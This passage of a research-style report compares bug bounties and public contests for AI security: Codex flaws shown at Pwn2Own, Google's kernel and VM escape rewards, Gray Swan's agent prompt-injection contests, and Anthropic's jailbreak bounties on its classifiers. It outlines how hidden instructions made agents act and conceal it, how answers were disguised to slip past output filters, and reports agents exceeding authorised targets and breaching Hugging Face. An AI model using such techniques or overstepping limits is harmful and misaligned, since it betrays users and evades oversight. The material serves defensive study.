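TrendAI announced after the contest that makers had 90 days to release fixes. OpenAI took about that long or somewhat less. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), on the Compass Security flaw, says that the flaw was reported to OpenAI on 2 June and that the advisory was published on 10 September, after OpenAI had issued an update. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026), on Kheirkhah's flaw, and its advisory on Tsuji's flaw give the same dates.

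That is 100 days from report to publication, and nearly four months from the first demonstration. The advisories don't give the date of the update, so users may have had the fix much earlier. They also don't explain why the report is dated more than two weeks after the contest, when TrendAI says makers received the details as part of the event. The advisories note the update but include no comment from OpenAI, and TrendAI's two accounts include no response from Anthropic or Cursor's maker.

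In February 2026 the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) reported a flaw to OpenAI that let code bypass a Codex sandbox. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour by 6 April, but a week later rejected the report as outside the scope of its bounty. The ZDI replied that it wanted no money and asked when a fix would come. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product, and on 17 April the ZDI gave notice that it would publish the flaw without a fix. Bounty scope is a bad basis for deciding which flaws to fix. Pwn2Own would not necessarily have helped, since its rules also covered only default settings.

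Four days after the contest, TrendAI extended its standing bounty to flaws in AI systems, so people who miss a place in the contest can sell their work at any time of year (Tarre, 2026, *TrendAI expands bug bounty to cover AI vulnerabilities*). Coding agents were targets again in Ireland in October, under tighter entry rules. The organisers capped entries at 80 and required entrants to have lifetime earnings of at least $15,000 from the ZDI (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). They could also admit up to ten newcomers at their discretion.

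The new rules should reduce the number of weak entries and let the organisers plan. They also favour people the ZDI already knows, which weakens one of the main advantages of an open call. Pinkie Pie, the teenager who broke Chrome in 2012, would have had to compete for one of the ten places. A contest on a hosted service, such as Vercel's, can avoid this limit because entrants don't need a stage or a time slot, although somebody still has to check their entries.

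The Zero Day Initiative's *Published Advisories* lists an advisory for another Codex flaw from Pwn2Own, published on 13 November. Its case number is far higher than those from Berlin, which suggests the flaw came from the Irish contest. If so, about five weeks passed between the demonstration and the advisory, compared with almost four months for the first Codex flaw shown in Berlin.

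## Google's standing rewards for kernel and virtual machine escapes

After Google ended the yearly Pwnium contest, it kept paying for escapes year-round and extended the rewards to software used by much of the cloud industry. Its kernelCTF programme pays people who take over the Linux kernel, which is roughly what an agent would need to do to get out of a container. Google also runs kvmCTF, which pays for escapes from virtual machines running on KVM, the layer beneath Firecracker and many other agent sandboxes. Such an escape crosses the compute boundary, as PwnEscape did.

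### Machines set aside for attack

Both programmes use the capture-the-flag format. In kernelCTF, Google starts a specific version of Linux in a virtual machine and runs the entrant's program there as an ordinary user, inside a restrictive sandbox. The flag is a secret stored outside the sandbox and readable only by root, so a program that returns it must have gained control of the kernel. *I Missed One TLB Shootdown* (Anand, 2026) describes capturing a flag this way as a hobby project, using a flaw that already had a public fix. Attacks on the virtual machine's isolation and on Google's host were out of bounds.

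In kvmCTF, an entrant reserves a time slot, starts with control of a virtual machine on a computer that Google provides, and tries to attack the host beneath it. Google (2024) also offers a version of the host with a memory-error detector switched on. Triggering the detector also earns a flag, so an entrant can prove a serious flaw without turning it into a complete attack.

No customers' work runs on these machines, so Google can safely offer rewards for crashing the host. Such rewards would have been reckless on Vercel's live service.

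### The rewards and how they changed

Google started its kernel rewards in 2020 under the name kCTF. In November 2021 it tripled them for at least three months, offering $31,337 for exploiting a flaw that already had a public patch and $50,337 for an unpatched flaw or a new technique (Google, 2021). The maximum later rose to $91,337, and then to $133,337 in August 2022. The $133,337 included bonuses of $21,000 for beating experimental defences Google had added to the kernel (SC Media lists them). The programme became kernelCTF in June 2023, with the same maximum.

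The kernelCTF rules that Google published, in a version from about 2024, break the reward into parts:

| What the entrant achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| First working attack on the current long-term version of Linux | $21,337 |
| The attack succeeds in at least 90% of runs | $10,000 more |
| It works without user namespaces, a Linux feature that exposes more of the kernel to ordinary users | $20,000 more |
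| It uses a zero-day | $20,000 more |
| The attack also works on the version of Linux that Google uses for containers | $21,000, or $10,500 if it needs certain often-abused features |

These add up to $92,337. The other $41,000 of the maximum is for breaking a kernel that has Google's experimental defences and for showing a new technique. The basic reward is lower than it was in 2021, and most of the money now depends on how the attack works. Google therefore pays more for an attack that would threaten a well-configured machine than for one that a cautious administrator could block by turning off a feature.

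The reward table for kvmCTF, which opened in June 2024, is simpler:

| What the entrant achieves on the host | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing to any chosen place in memory | $100,000 |
| Reading from any chosen place in memory | $50,000 |
| Writing only at some distance from a fixed point | $50,000 |
| Crashing the host | $20,000 |
| Reading only at some distance from a fixed point | $10,000 |

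Both reward scales seem to have stayed in place into late 2026. Awards reported that year exactly match the older kernelCTF figures, and Google paid the full $250,000 for a kvmCTF escape. SecurityWeek reported that Google cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their former size over the same period.

### Who has won

By June 2023 Google had paid $1.8 million for kernel exploits, according to Google (2023), which drew lessons from 42 submissions. Google numbers every kernelCTF submission, whether or not it wins, and Anand's, in September 2026, was number 659. His flag was genuine, but it did not earn the basic reward for the kernel version he attacked because another entrant had already taken that reward slot.

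Several of the 2026 winners relied on AI. Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) describes a system of language models that finds flaws, tests them and writes attacks. By April it had found more than 300 kernel bugs, one of which earned $10,500, the lower rate for Google's container system. The same firm then won $92,337 for GhostLock, a memory-safety flaw present in every major distribution since 2011. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) reports that its attack escaped from a container and worked 97% of the time. gHale's *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (2026) reports that a team at Seoul National University received the same amount for a flaw called Bad Epoll. An entrant receives $92,337 for earning every item in the first table.

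The top kvmCTF prize took longer to win. The first publicly known winner seems to be Hyunwoo Kim, who announced in July 2026 that he had used a zero-day in the contest. *Januscape* (Kim, 2026) describes a memory-safety flaw in KVM itself that lets code in a virtual machine escape to the host on both Intel and AMD processors. The flaw threatens hosts that accept strangers' virtual machines and let customers run other virtual machines inside them. *ITScape* (Kim, 2026), published a month earlier, describes a separate escape affecting KVM on Arm processors.

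Januscape had been in Linux for about 16 years, so it was already there when kvmCTF opened. For roughly two years, kvmCTF offered $250,000 for a flaw of this kind, and nobody is known to have collected. The lack of a known winner did not mean that KVM was safe, and a two-week contest without a winner is even weaker evidence of safety.

### Keeping the exploit from Google

In 2012 Google required winners to show it every part of their attack at once. Under kernelCTF, Google won't look at the details of an unfixed Linux flaw until a patch exists. The difference makes sense because Google could fix Chrome itself within a day, whereas volunteers and many companies maintain Linux, so seeing the details early would only give Google a dangerous secret to protect.

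An entrant with a zero-day first captures the flag, then packs the exploit into a file and computes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Google receives only the flag and the hash at this stage. Within seven days, the entrant must report the flaw to the kernel's security team. Once a patch is out, the entrant has another seven days to give Google the details, and Google can then use the hash to check that the exploit is the one that captured the flag. In the meantime, the entrant keeps a claim on the reward, even if somebody else reads the new patch and submits an attack first. A flaw the entrant has already reported elsewhere, such as at Pwn2Own, does not qualify as a zero-day.

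kvmCTF accepts only zero-days and likewise leaves the details with the entrant until the patch is public.

Entrants to kernelCTF must then publish the exploit itself. Google recommends waiting 30 days after the flaw is disclosed, and it pays only after it has added the exploit and a written explanation to a public archive. Entrants who publish later than recommended delay their payment, but they are not paid earlier for publishing sooner. The rules make a premature announcement like Vercel's less likely, since Google shares a flaw's details only after entrants submit them, which for a zero-day means after the patch.

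Google wants the exploits published so that researchers can learn from one another's techniques and people who build defences can test them against real attacks. Its *kernelCTF exploit submission style guide* asks entrants to arrange their code so that a reader can follow the whole attack from its main function.

### What the entries changed

Google's 2023 review found that 60% of the past year's submissions had exploited io_uring, a part of Linux that speeds up reading and writing data. Google had paid about $1 million in rewards for those exploits. Every submission that beat the experimental defences had also exploited io_uring. Google turned the feature off in ChromeOS and on its own production servers, and blocked Android apps from reaching it. It also removed io_uring from the main kernelCTF target, so entrants had to exploit other flaws.

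Some of that 60% may have come from people who looked for flaws in io_uring because others had already won money there, so the figure is weak evidence of how many flaws the rest of the kernel contained. But attackers can also learn from those wins to look at io_uring. Removing a feature also protects against flaws in it that nobody has found yet, which patching individual flaws does not.

The experimental defences had more mixed results. Google designed them to block common ways of turning a small memory error into control of the kernel, then paid people to get past them. One defence in the later test kernel scatters similar pieces of data among randomly chosen areas of memory, so an attacker cannot reliably place one next to another. Google counts an attack on that kernel only if it works at least 70% of the time, because a lucky guess would show little about the defence. It also updates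 this kernel less often, so that entrants can use known flaws and concentrate on beating the defence instead of finding new ones.

An AI developer could copy that last idea by planting a known flaw in one layer of its sandbox and paying entrants to get past the next. It would then learn whether the second layer holds without waiting for somebody to find a zero-day in the first.

### Does a public archive help attackers?

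The obvious objection to Google's archive is that some machines, including Google's own phones, stay unpatched for far longer than 30 days. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, traced fixes for 17 kernel flaws they had exploited on Android. For the eight combinations of flaw and phone that received a fix during the study, the fix took a median of 181 days to get from the main version of Linux to Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. An exploit published on Google's recommended schedule could be available for about five months before the phone's owner could install the fix. The sample is small, but 64.1% of the Pixel factory releases they checked contained at least one of the flaws after it was publicly listed.

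Google replies that 30 days gives the industry time to patch. That is roughly true for kernel maintainers but clearly not for phones. When Google's standard Android kernels received a fix, the median delay was 21.5 days.

A better defence of the archive is that keeping the exploits secret would no longer achieve much. Shehada and Qian gave an AI agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the public patch for each flaw but no access to the web. Ten of the flaws already had published exploits, from kernelCTF or elsewhere, and the agent built working attacks for seven of them, including GhostLock. Bad Epoll was one of the three failures. The agent gained control of its test device but ran out of budget before it could pass the independent check. The model's training data may have included some of the published exploits, so its success rate could be lower on flaws that are entirely new to it.

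Starting from a working exploit makes an attack much cheaper to develop. Across all 17 successes, the median cost of developing an attack was $321, and the average was $1,692 once the researchers counted screening and failed attempts. Adapting one of the finished attacks to a newer or neighbouring version of Android's kernel cost a median of $12 to $33 and worked in all 34 trials. But a criminal group that expects to profit from thousands of phones can easily afford $1,692. The savings also applied to exploits already written for Android. A server exploit from Google's archive would need more work, because Android denies ordinary apps many of the routes such exploits use.

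The best-documented reuse of the archive is in AI research. *ExploitGym* (2026), which describes the benchmark OpenAI's agents were attempting when they attacked Hugging Face, took tasks from kernelCTF submissions. Each of these tasks reduces a full exploit to a small program that triggers the flaw, and the AI agent has to develop the rest. This gives researchers a realistic test, but developers could also train models on the same material. The published kernel exploit that OpenAI's agents used in July may or may not have come from Google's archive, but it shows that an agent inside a sandbox can use what defenders publish if it can reach the web and its operator has left the machine unpatched.

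Kim privately notified the Linux distributions about Januscape and waited until the agreed embargo ended. He then released a program that crashes the host but does not take control of it, and kept the full escape to himself, according to Captain Awesome in *16-Year-Old Linux KVM Flaw Lets Guest VMs Escape to Host*. Operators can use the program to test whether a patch works, but vandals can also use it to knock other customers offline. The security firm SecureLayer7 had seen no widespread attacks when it wrote about the flaw that summer, but worried about cloud operators that patch slowly.

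For virtual machine escapes, Kim's approach seems better than full publication after 30 days. Few people need the complete attack to build defences, and a successful attack can expose many customers at once. The case for publishing ordinary kernel exploits is stronger, because defenders have visibly used them and agents can now rebuild many of them from the patches.

### A permanent offer or two weeks in August

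A permanent programme lets people report a flaw when they find it. Kim did not have to save Januscape for a conference and hope it would still work by then. But kernelCTF still encourages some of the waiting that Google had complained about with Pwnium. Only the first successful entry for each long-term kernel version earns the main reward, and a new version arrives every two to four weeks. Someone with three zero-days therefore has a reason to submit one per version, which leaves users exposed to the others in the meantime. kvmCTF publishes a fixed reward for each result, which suits a host that wants to learn of every flaw as soon as possible.

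Vercel's fixed dates had the advantage of giving people a reason to start. pwn.ai started when Vercel announced the challenge and had its first lead within three days, for a top award of $50,000. Google had been offering five times as much for two years. That doesn't prove that deadlines work better than money, because the tasks differed. kvmCTF asks for a flaw in KVM, and PwnEscape was in the host's networking code, so it might not have qualified. If it had, the memory leak shown on Vercel's live service would have earned between $10,000 and $50,000 on Google's scale, depending on how freely the attacker could choose what to read. Researchers also had much better AI tools in the second half of 2026, when both escapes became public, than at kvmCTF's launch in 2024.

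Google's design works best at triage. A person has to read an ordinary bug report to tell whether it is nonsense, and AI has made nonsense easy to produce. Google stopped taking AI-generated reports in its bounty for open-source software in March 2026, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Months later, kernelCTF was still paying for flaws that AI had found. A false claim cannot produce a flag, and an automatic test measures how often the exploit works, so Google doesn't need to ask who or what wrote it. Staff still have to review the explanation and decide whether a technique is new, but only for entries that have already worked. A two-week contest can also use flags, and would probably need them more, since all its reports arrive together.

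The permanent format costs more to run because Google has to maintain the targets, update them every few weeks and keep people available to judge entries, even in months when nothing interesting arrives. That is a good reason for a smaller AI developer not to build its own version of kernelCTF. It already benefits from Google's, because a fix for Linux or KVM reaches everyone who installs it. Its money would be better spent on the parts that Google's programmes leave out, such as the firewall around its agents, the package server they download from and the system that holds their keys.

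## The Gray Swan competitions: open attacks on agents' conduct

Google's standing rewards pay for breaking a sandbox. An attacker can also trick an agent into misusing its legitimate access, as the phishing exercise at Anthropic showed. The AI security company Gray Swan runs public contests for this second kind of attack, where entrants try to make an agent break its own rules. The results matter for containment because they indicate how far a developer can rely on the model's judgement when deciding what an agent can access.

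In the first contest, held in September and October 2024, 631 people competed to attack 25 models for $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan. Most AI products were still chatbots then. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that open models from Chinese laboratories often failed within minutes, and that clever entrants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Later contests gave the models tools, so a successful attack could make a model take an action as well as produce forbidden text.

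### The spring 2025 challenge

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on 22 models, some of them unreleased, which entrants saw only under code names. The UK's AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed. Each model played an agent in 44 invented settings. In one it was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and in another an assistant in charge of a calendar. An attack succeeded if, for example, the clerk revealed another patient's record or the assistant deleted a year of appointments. Entrants could chat with the agent directly in some settings, but in others they could only plant text in something it would read, such as a log file or a CV.

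*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which roughly 62,000 succeeded. Entrants successfully attacked every model in every scenario. Attacks planted in text the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in chat. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, at 36.8% against 4.2%. Agents were therefore most vulnerable in the situation that matters most for containment, where a stranger's text leads an agent to run a real command.

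These rates are higher than those Gray Swan (2025) published in May, which range from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Gray Swan divided successes by all chats, while Zou and colleagues divided them by user sessions, each of which presumably often contained several chats. Both methods can be used to rank models or types of attack, but not to estimate the odds that a real attack will succeed.

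If an attack required the agent to take an action, a program checked whether the agent had issued the forbidden command with the right details. Three language models voted on attacks that aimed to make the agent write something forbidden. Entrants could appeal a few times a day, first to a stronger model and then to a person at AISI. Gray Swan (2025) announced the US AI Safety Institute as a second judge on 2 April, four days before the competition ended.

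The automatic judges accepted some dubious entries. In a scenario that barred the agent from writing French, one entrant had it repeat a single word that French shares with English. In another, entrants had to make the agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, and one persuaded it that the vials were ten times as strong, so it believed the price was fair. Zou and colleagues attribute such errors partly to weak judge models and partly to cases that nobody had foreseen when writing the criteria. Google's kernel programme has far fewer such errors because it uses flags.

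### From contest entries to a benchmark

After the contest, Zou and colleagues filtered the winning attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pairing of model and scenario. They ran the resulting 4,700 attacks, called the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, against 19 models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten.

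A benchmark like this is cheap to reuse. Zou and colleagues tested attacks from one model on the others, and running the models for these experiments cost around $1,000. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models generally worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, which requires an attacker to change only the harmful request, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A developer therefore has reason to care about attacks on its competitors' models, which its own testers may never see.

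Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably made agents safer. Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as ten times the size of GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded slightly more often, in 2.58% of chats against 2.41%. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little but did not help o3-mini, where attacks succeeded in 4.75% of chats at its high reasoning setting and 4.23% at its ordinary one.

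### Planted instructions that the user never notices

Gray Swan's contest in late 2025 covered only attacks that used planted text. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing message gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline without knowing that anything went wrong.

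*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts, 8,648 of them successful. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, worked on the analysis with several AI developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, but that the models differed sharply.

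Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and Opus in 13. The models' general ability explained little of the difference. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Gemini on a test of hard science questions, but attacks on it succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, though, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's capability.

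The published rates understate containment failures because they mostly count only attacks that stayed hidden. Gemini carried out the planted action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. If an agent sends a company's accounts to a stranger, containment has failed even if the agent then admits it.

Even a 0.5% success rate is high for an agent that reads strangers' text all day. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and nobody broke Opus in 24 of the scenarios. But successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that entrants were running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted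 text from steering it. A network boundary that blocks the accounts from leaving works no matter how often attacks on the agent succeed.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The first result comes from few attacks, and many attacks failed on a second try even against the model they had beaten. Still, it agrees with the 2025 finding, and it means that attacks that work on the most resistant model are the most dangerous to leak.

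### Who received the attacks

In spring 2025, the developers that co-sponsored the contest received the full set of attacks. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, entrants had to keep their own attacks private until 30 days after the contest ended. Zou and colleagues planned to release test cases but keep the benchmark's leaderboard private, so that developers could not tune their models to known attacks and others could not misuse those attacks. Gray Swan withheld the names of seven models at their developers' request. All seven ranked between ninth and eighteenth, so customers could not tell whether a product they used was among them.

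Gray Swan shared less with developers after the later contest. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while AISI and CAISI received everything. The public received the scenarios and the judging software, which anyone can use to test their own attacks, but very few of the contest's attacks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that developers can use the attacks they receive to train defences, and that withholding the rest keeps the benchmark valid for future models.

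Withholding the attacks is easier to defend here than withholding a flaw in Linux. Publishing a kernel flaw does limited harm once most people have installed the patch, but no single patch can fix a template that works on nine models from different developers. Each developer can retrain its model or add a filter, but there is no point at which all of them are known to be safe. Other organisers have still chosen to publish. The Microsoft contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), for example, released its attacks as a public dataset.

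Gray Swan's own exception is questionable. It published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed against every closed model, and Dziemian calls them safe to publish "without compromising proprietary systems". But Qwen is open-weight, so other companies may be running copies that Alibaba cannot update. This protected the developers that had worked with Gray Swan and left any risk with Qwen's users. The added danger is probably small, since most of the methods were familiar. Still, it would have been fairer to publish only attacks that no longer worked on any model in common use.

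### What the crowd added

Gray Swan says that large public contests provide evidence "that internal testing alone often misses", and its *Test Safety at Scale* promises to find flaws that customers' own teams can't. The company sells this service. No direct comparison exists, because nobody gave an in-house team the same models, scenarios and time.

The best indirect evidence is who submitted the strongest attacks. In the later contest, one entrant submitted all 63 versions of a template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other widely effective templates came from one person each. A developer that hired half a dozen testers could easily have missed all four people. But Dziemian and colleagues note that some of the most successful strategies were forms of social pressure that researchers had described long before, which a competent in-house team would have tried.

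The activity was also concentrated in a small group. About 50 people accounted for 88% of it, few enough for a large developer to hire. Gray Swan similarly invites top performers to work on private tests, and in 2025 it and AISI offered the ten best entrants fast-tracked job interviews. An open contest may be most useful for finding such people, since a developer cannot recruit testers it does not know about.

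Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model in November 2026, tested its Beam model both in-house and with outside attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in-house tests in which staff planted one fixed message in what the agent read. Beam obeyed the message in 3.1% of cases in one test set and 3.6% in the other. A short standing instruction to ignore such text reduced those rates to 0.3% and zero. Gray Swan then attacked Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that varies its approach and makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts at planting instructions rarely worked, but repeated attempts could succeed in most scenarios.

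The two tests used different scenarios, and Reflection had warned that testing with a fixed message doesn't show how an agent would fare against attackers who adapt. Even so, a developer that saw only the in-house figures would have thought the problem nearly solved. The in-house test lacked an opponent that learns from failure. Such an opponent doesn't have to be human, but Gray Swan trained Shade partly on attacks that people had submitted to its contests, so public entries can improve private tests long after a contest ends.

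A contest also compares developers' models under the same conditions, which no developer can do alone. Anthropic proposed the late 2025 contest and its model did best, but entrants did not know which model was which. They saw only code names, in an order that varied from person to person. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people.

### What the prizes rewarded

Gray Swan divided the 2025 prizes as follows:

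| Prize | Total | How entrants earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Breaking the most combinations of model and scenario |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | A proportional share for each successful break |
| First breaks | $25,800 | Being first to break a model in every scenario of a weekly round |
| Excessive refusals | $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that a model refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 for a first success, for up to 50 people |

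About three-quarters of the prize money rewarded the number of breaks. An entrant could score once for each combination of model and scenario, so a single method that worked on all 22 models in one scenario scored 22 times. Vercel paid only once per root cause. Gray Swan's scheme is good for measuring many models, but it gives an entrant with a working method little reason to look for a different one. It may also exaggerate how well attacks transfer, because entrants had a strong incentive to adapt a successful attack to the next model. The five leading entrants each finished with 924 breaks, which suggests that they had run out of combinations to break. Gray Swan ranked them by speed.

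The prizes worked out to less than $3 per successful attack, compared with the reported $50,000 for PwnEscape. At the lower price, a developer gets thousands of variations on known weaknesses, which are useful for training. To find a new kind of attack, a developer would do better to offer a few large prizes for methods unlike any already submitted. The small prize for excessive refusals is worth copying, because a model can score perfectly on all the other measures by refusing every request.

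Entrants were self-selected and chose which models and scenarios to attack. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is resistant or that beginners made many attempts on it. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people who attacked it, but the skill of those people may still have differed between models.

The scenarios were also easier than real attacks in some ways and harder in others. In the later contest, entrants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would seldom have either advantage. The organisers had also asked developers to turn off the filters that some of them normally run alongside a model. But the entrant's text had only one chance to work in each conversation, whereas a real attacker might build trust over several messages. Because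 the tools were simulated, the contests could not measure how much damage a hijacked agent would do inside a company, which depends on the files, keys and addresses the company lets it use.

Agents can also break limits without an attacker's prompting, as OpenAI's agents did when they breached Hugging Face. Gray Swan tests for this with a private benchmark in which an agent can finish a task honestly or by breaking a stated limit. In one hacking exercise, Beam kept to its authorised targets in all five runs when it could solve the exercise that way. When it could solve the exercise only by going beyond them, it did so in four of five runs. The sample is very small, but seemingly impossible tasks also played a large part in the Hugging Face attack. A contest that pays people to mislead agents would not reveal this tendency.

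### The contests of 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the planted-text contest with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. A $300,000 contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black opened in October, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants attack the software that runs agents in actual products, which should partly address the complaint about artificial scenarios. Reflection's November report describes the contest as still under way.

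The newer models are much harder to break, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to try. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but only because the company worked to keep them interested, and it has added exercises for beginners. The best performer in its original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne, someone a developer would be unlikely to hire as a security tester. If such people stop entering, a falling success rate could reflect either better models or less skilled entrants.

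Contests with capable agents also carry the risk that an agent will escape its sandbox. In public contests, Gray Swan uses only models with their safeguards on. It sometimes uses models without them in private contests, where it vets the participants and has them sign confidentiality agreements. Its staff and outside testers try to escape from the simulated environments, and the company monitors the agents for signs that one has found a zero-day and broken out. A person must steer each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that goes astray. A developer that invites the public to corrupt its agents relies on its sandbox to contain any that are corrupted, so it should have testers attack the sandbox before the contest.

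## Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties: invited testers and open calls

Anyone can enter Gray Swan's contests, but the developers whose models it tests usually choose who takes part in their own tests. Anthropic has tried both approaches with its jailbreak filters. It invited vetted testers to break them in 2024, then let anyone attack a later version for a week in February 2025. OpenAI pays members of the public who find ordinary security flaws but runs its most sensitive tests under confidentiality agreements. Neither company is known to have held a public contest to escape its own sandboxes, so these programmes are the best guide to how either would run one.

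### One kind of filter, two groups of attackers

The filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are AI models that read what a user sends to Claude and what Claude writes back. They stop the exchange if it seems to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic mainly wants to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions. An amateur would need many correct answers in a row to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful.

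Anthropic gave the invited testers access to filters it had not yet released, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It admitted about half of the 800 applicants. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that an older Claude model scored the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and that Anthropic took the highest scorers. The testers had to find a single method that made Claude answer ten forbidden questions.

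Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nine of the 113 reports described jailbreaks that got answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed universal but exploited a fault in the software around the filters, which let through up to 128 more tokens after a filter was triggered. Testing the filters alone would have missed this fault.

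Anthropic's public demonstration had eight levels to pass, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of both tests, and the table adds details from Sharma and colleagues.

| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Open demonstration, 3 to 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (plausibly 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
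| Duration | About two months | One week |
| Feedback | Usually one retry per report, after grading | An automatic grader that entrants could use repeatedly |
| Top reward | $15,000 per report | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The figure of 339 is also the number of people who passed the first level, so it probably leaves out those who tried and failed. Four entrants passed all eight levels. Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first to do so and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and chose to pay the other two as well. It announced the prizes only on the third day, so the early entrants had started without the promise of a prize.

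The public found in a week what the invited testers had missed in two months, but its task was easier. The invited testers faced a prototype so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic then widened the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds, and the updated filters added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The questions also differed, and the public could check each answer with the grader, which Anthropic acknowledged was more help than a real attacker would have. Any of these differences could explain the result, even if the public was no more skilled than the invited testers.

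The cost per hour of attack was similar, at about $20 for the invited test and $15 for the demonstration. Contest organisers can learn more from the timing. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and all four successes came on the last two. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it could have announced that hundreds of people had failed.

The invited test also had a problem with grading. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports had mostly fooled the scoring system, for example with very long answers that happened to contain the expected terms. Anthropic's later grader sometimes refused to grade the dangerous text. Flags like Google's would avoid both problems in a sandbox contest.

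### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic kept the filters unchanged during the demonstration so that everyone attacked the same target, and redesigned them later. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in the original design, which used one filter for the user's input and another for Claude's output. Attackers could have Claude disguise an answer so that it looked harmless to the output filter, which checked the answer without the question. Anthropic's replacement checks the input and output together. Some winners of the demonstration had disguised answers in this way, so the public attack may have contributed to the redesign, though Cunningham and colleagues credit "additional testing" in general.

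Anthropic kept using invited testers. It offered them up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and later raised the maximum to $35,000. This time the testers succeeded. They found four universal jailbreaks in the older two-filter design, after a self-reported average of 27 hours' work, and one in the replacement, after 100 hours. The first invited group therefore probably failed more because the prototype was strict than because entry was restricted.

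Anthropic next built a version that uses less compute, in which a small filter screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Bounty testers found no universal jailbreak in it. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have thought this version safer than it was.

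Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the version built for everyday use. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. This result is encouraging but not conclusive. At the rate at which testers found weaknesses in the oldest design, the same number of attempts would have produced between three and four, so luck could account for part of the improvement. The gain in usability is clearer, since this version refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests.

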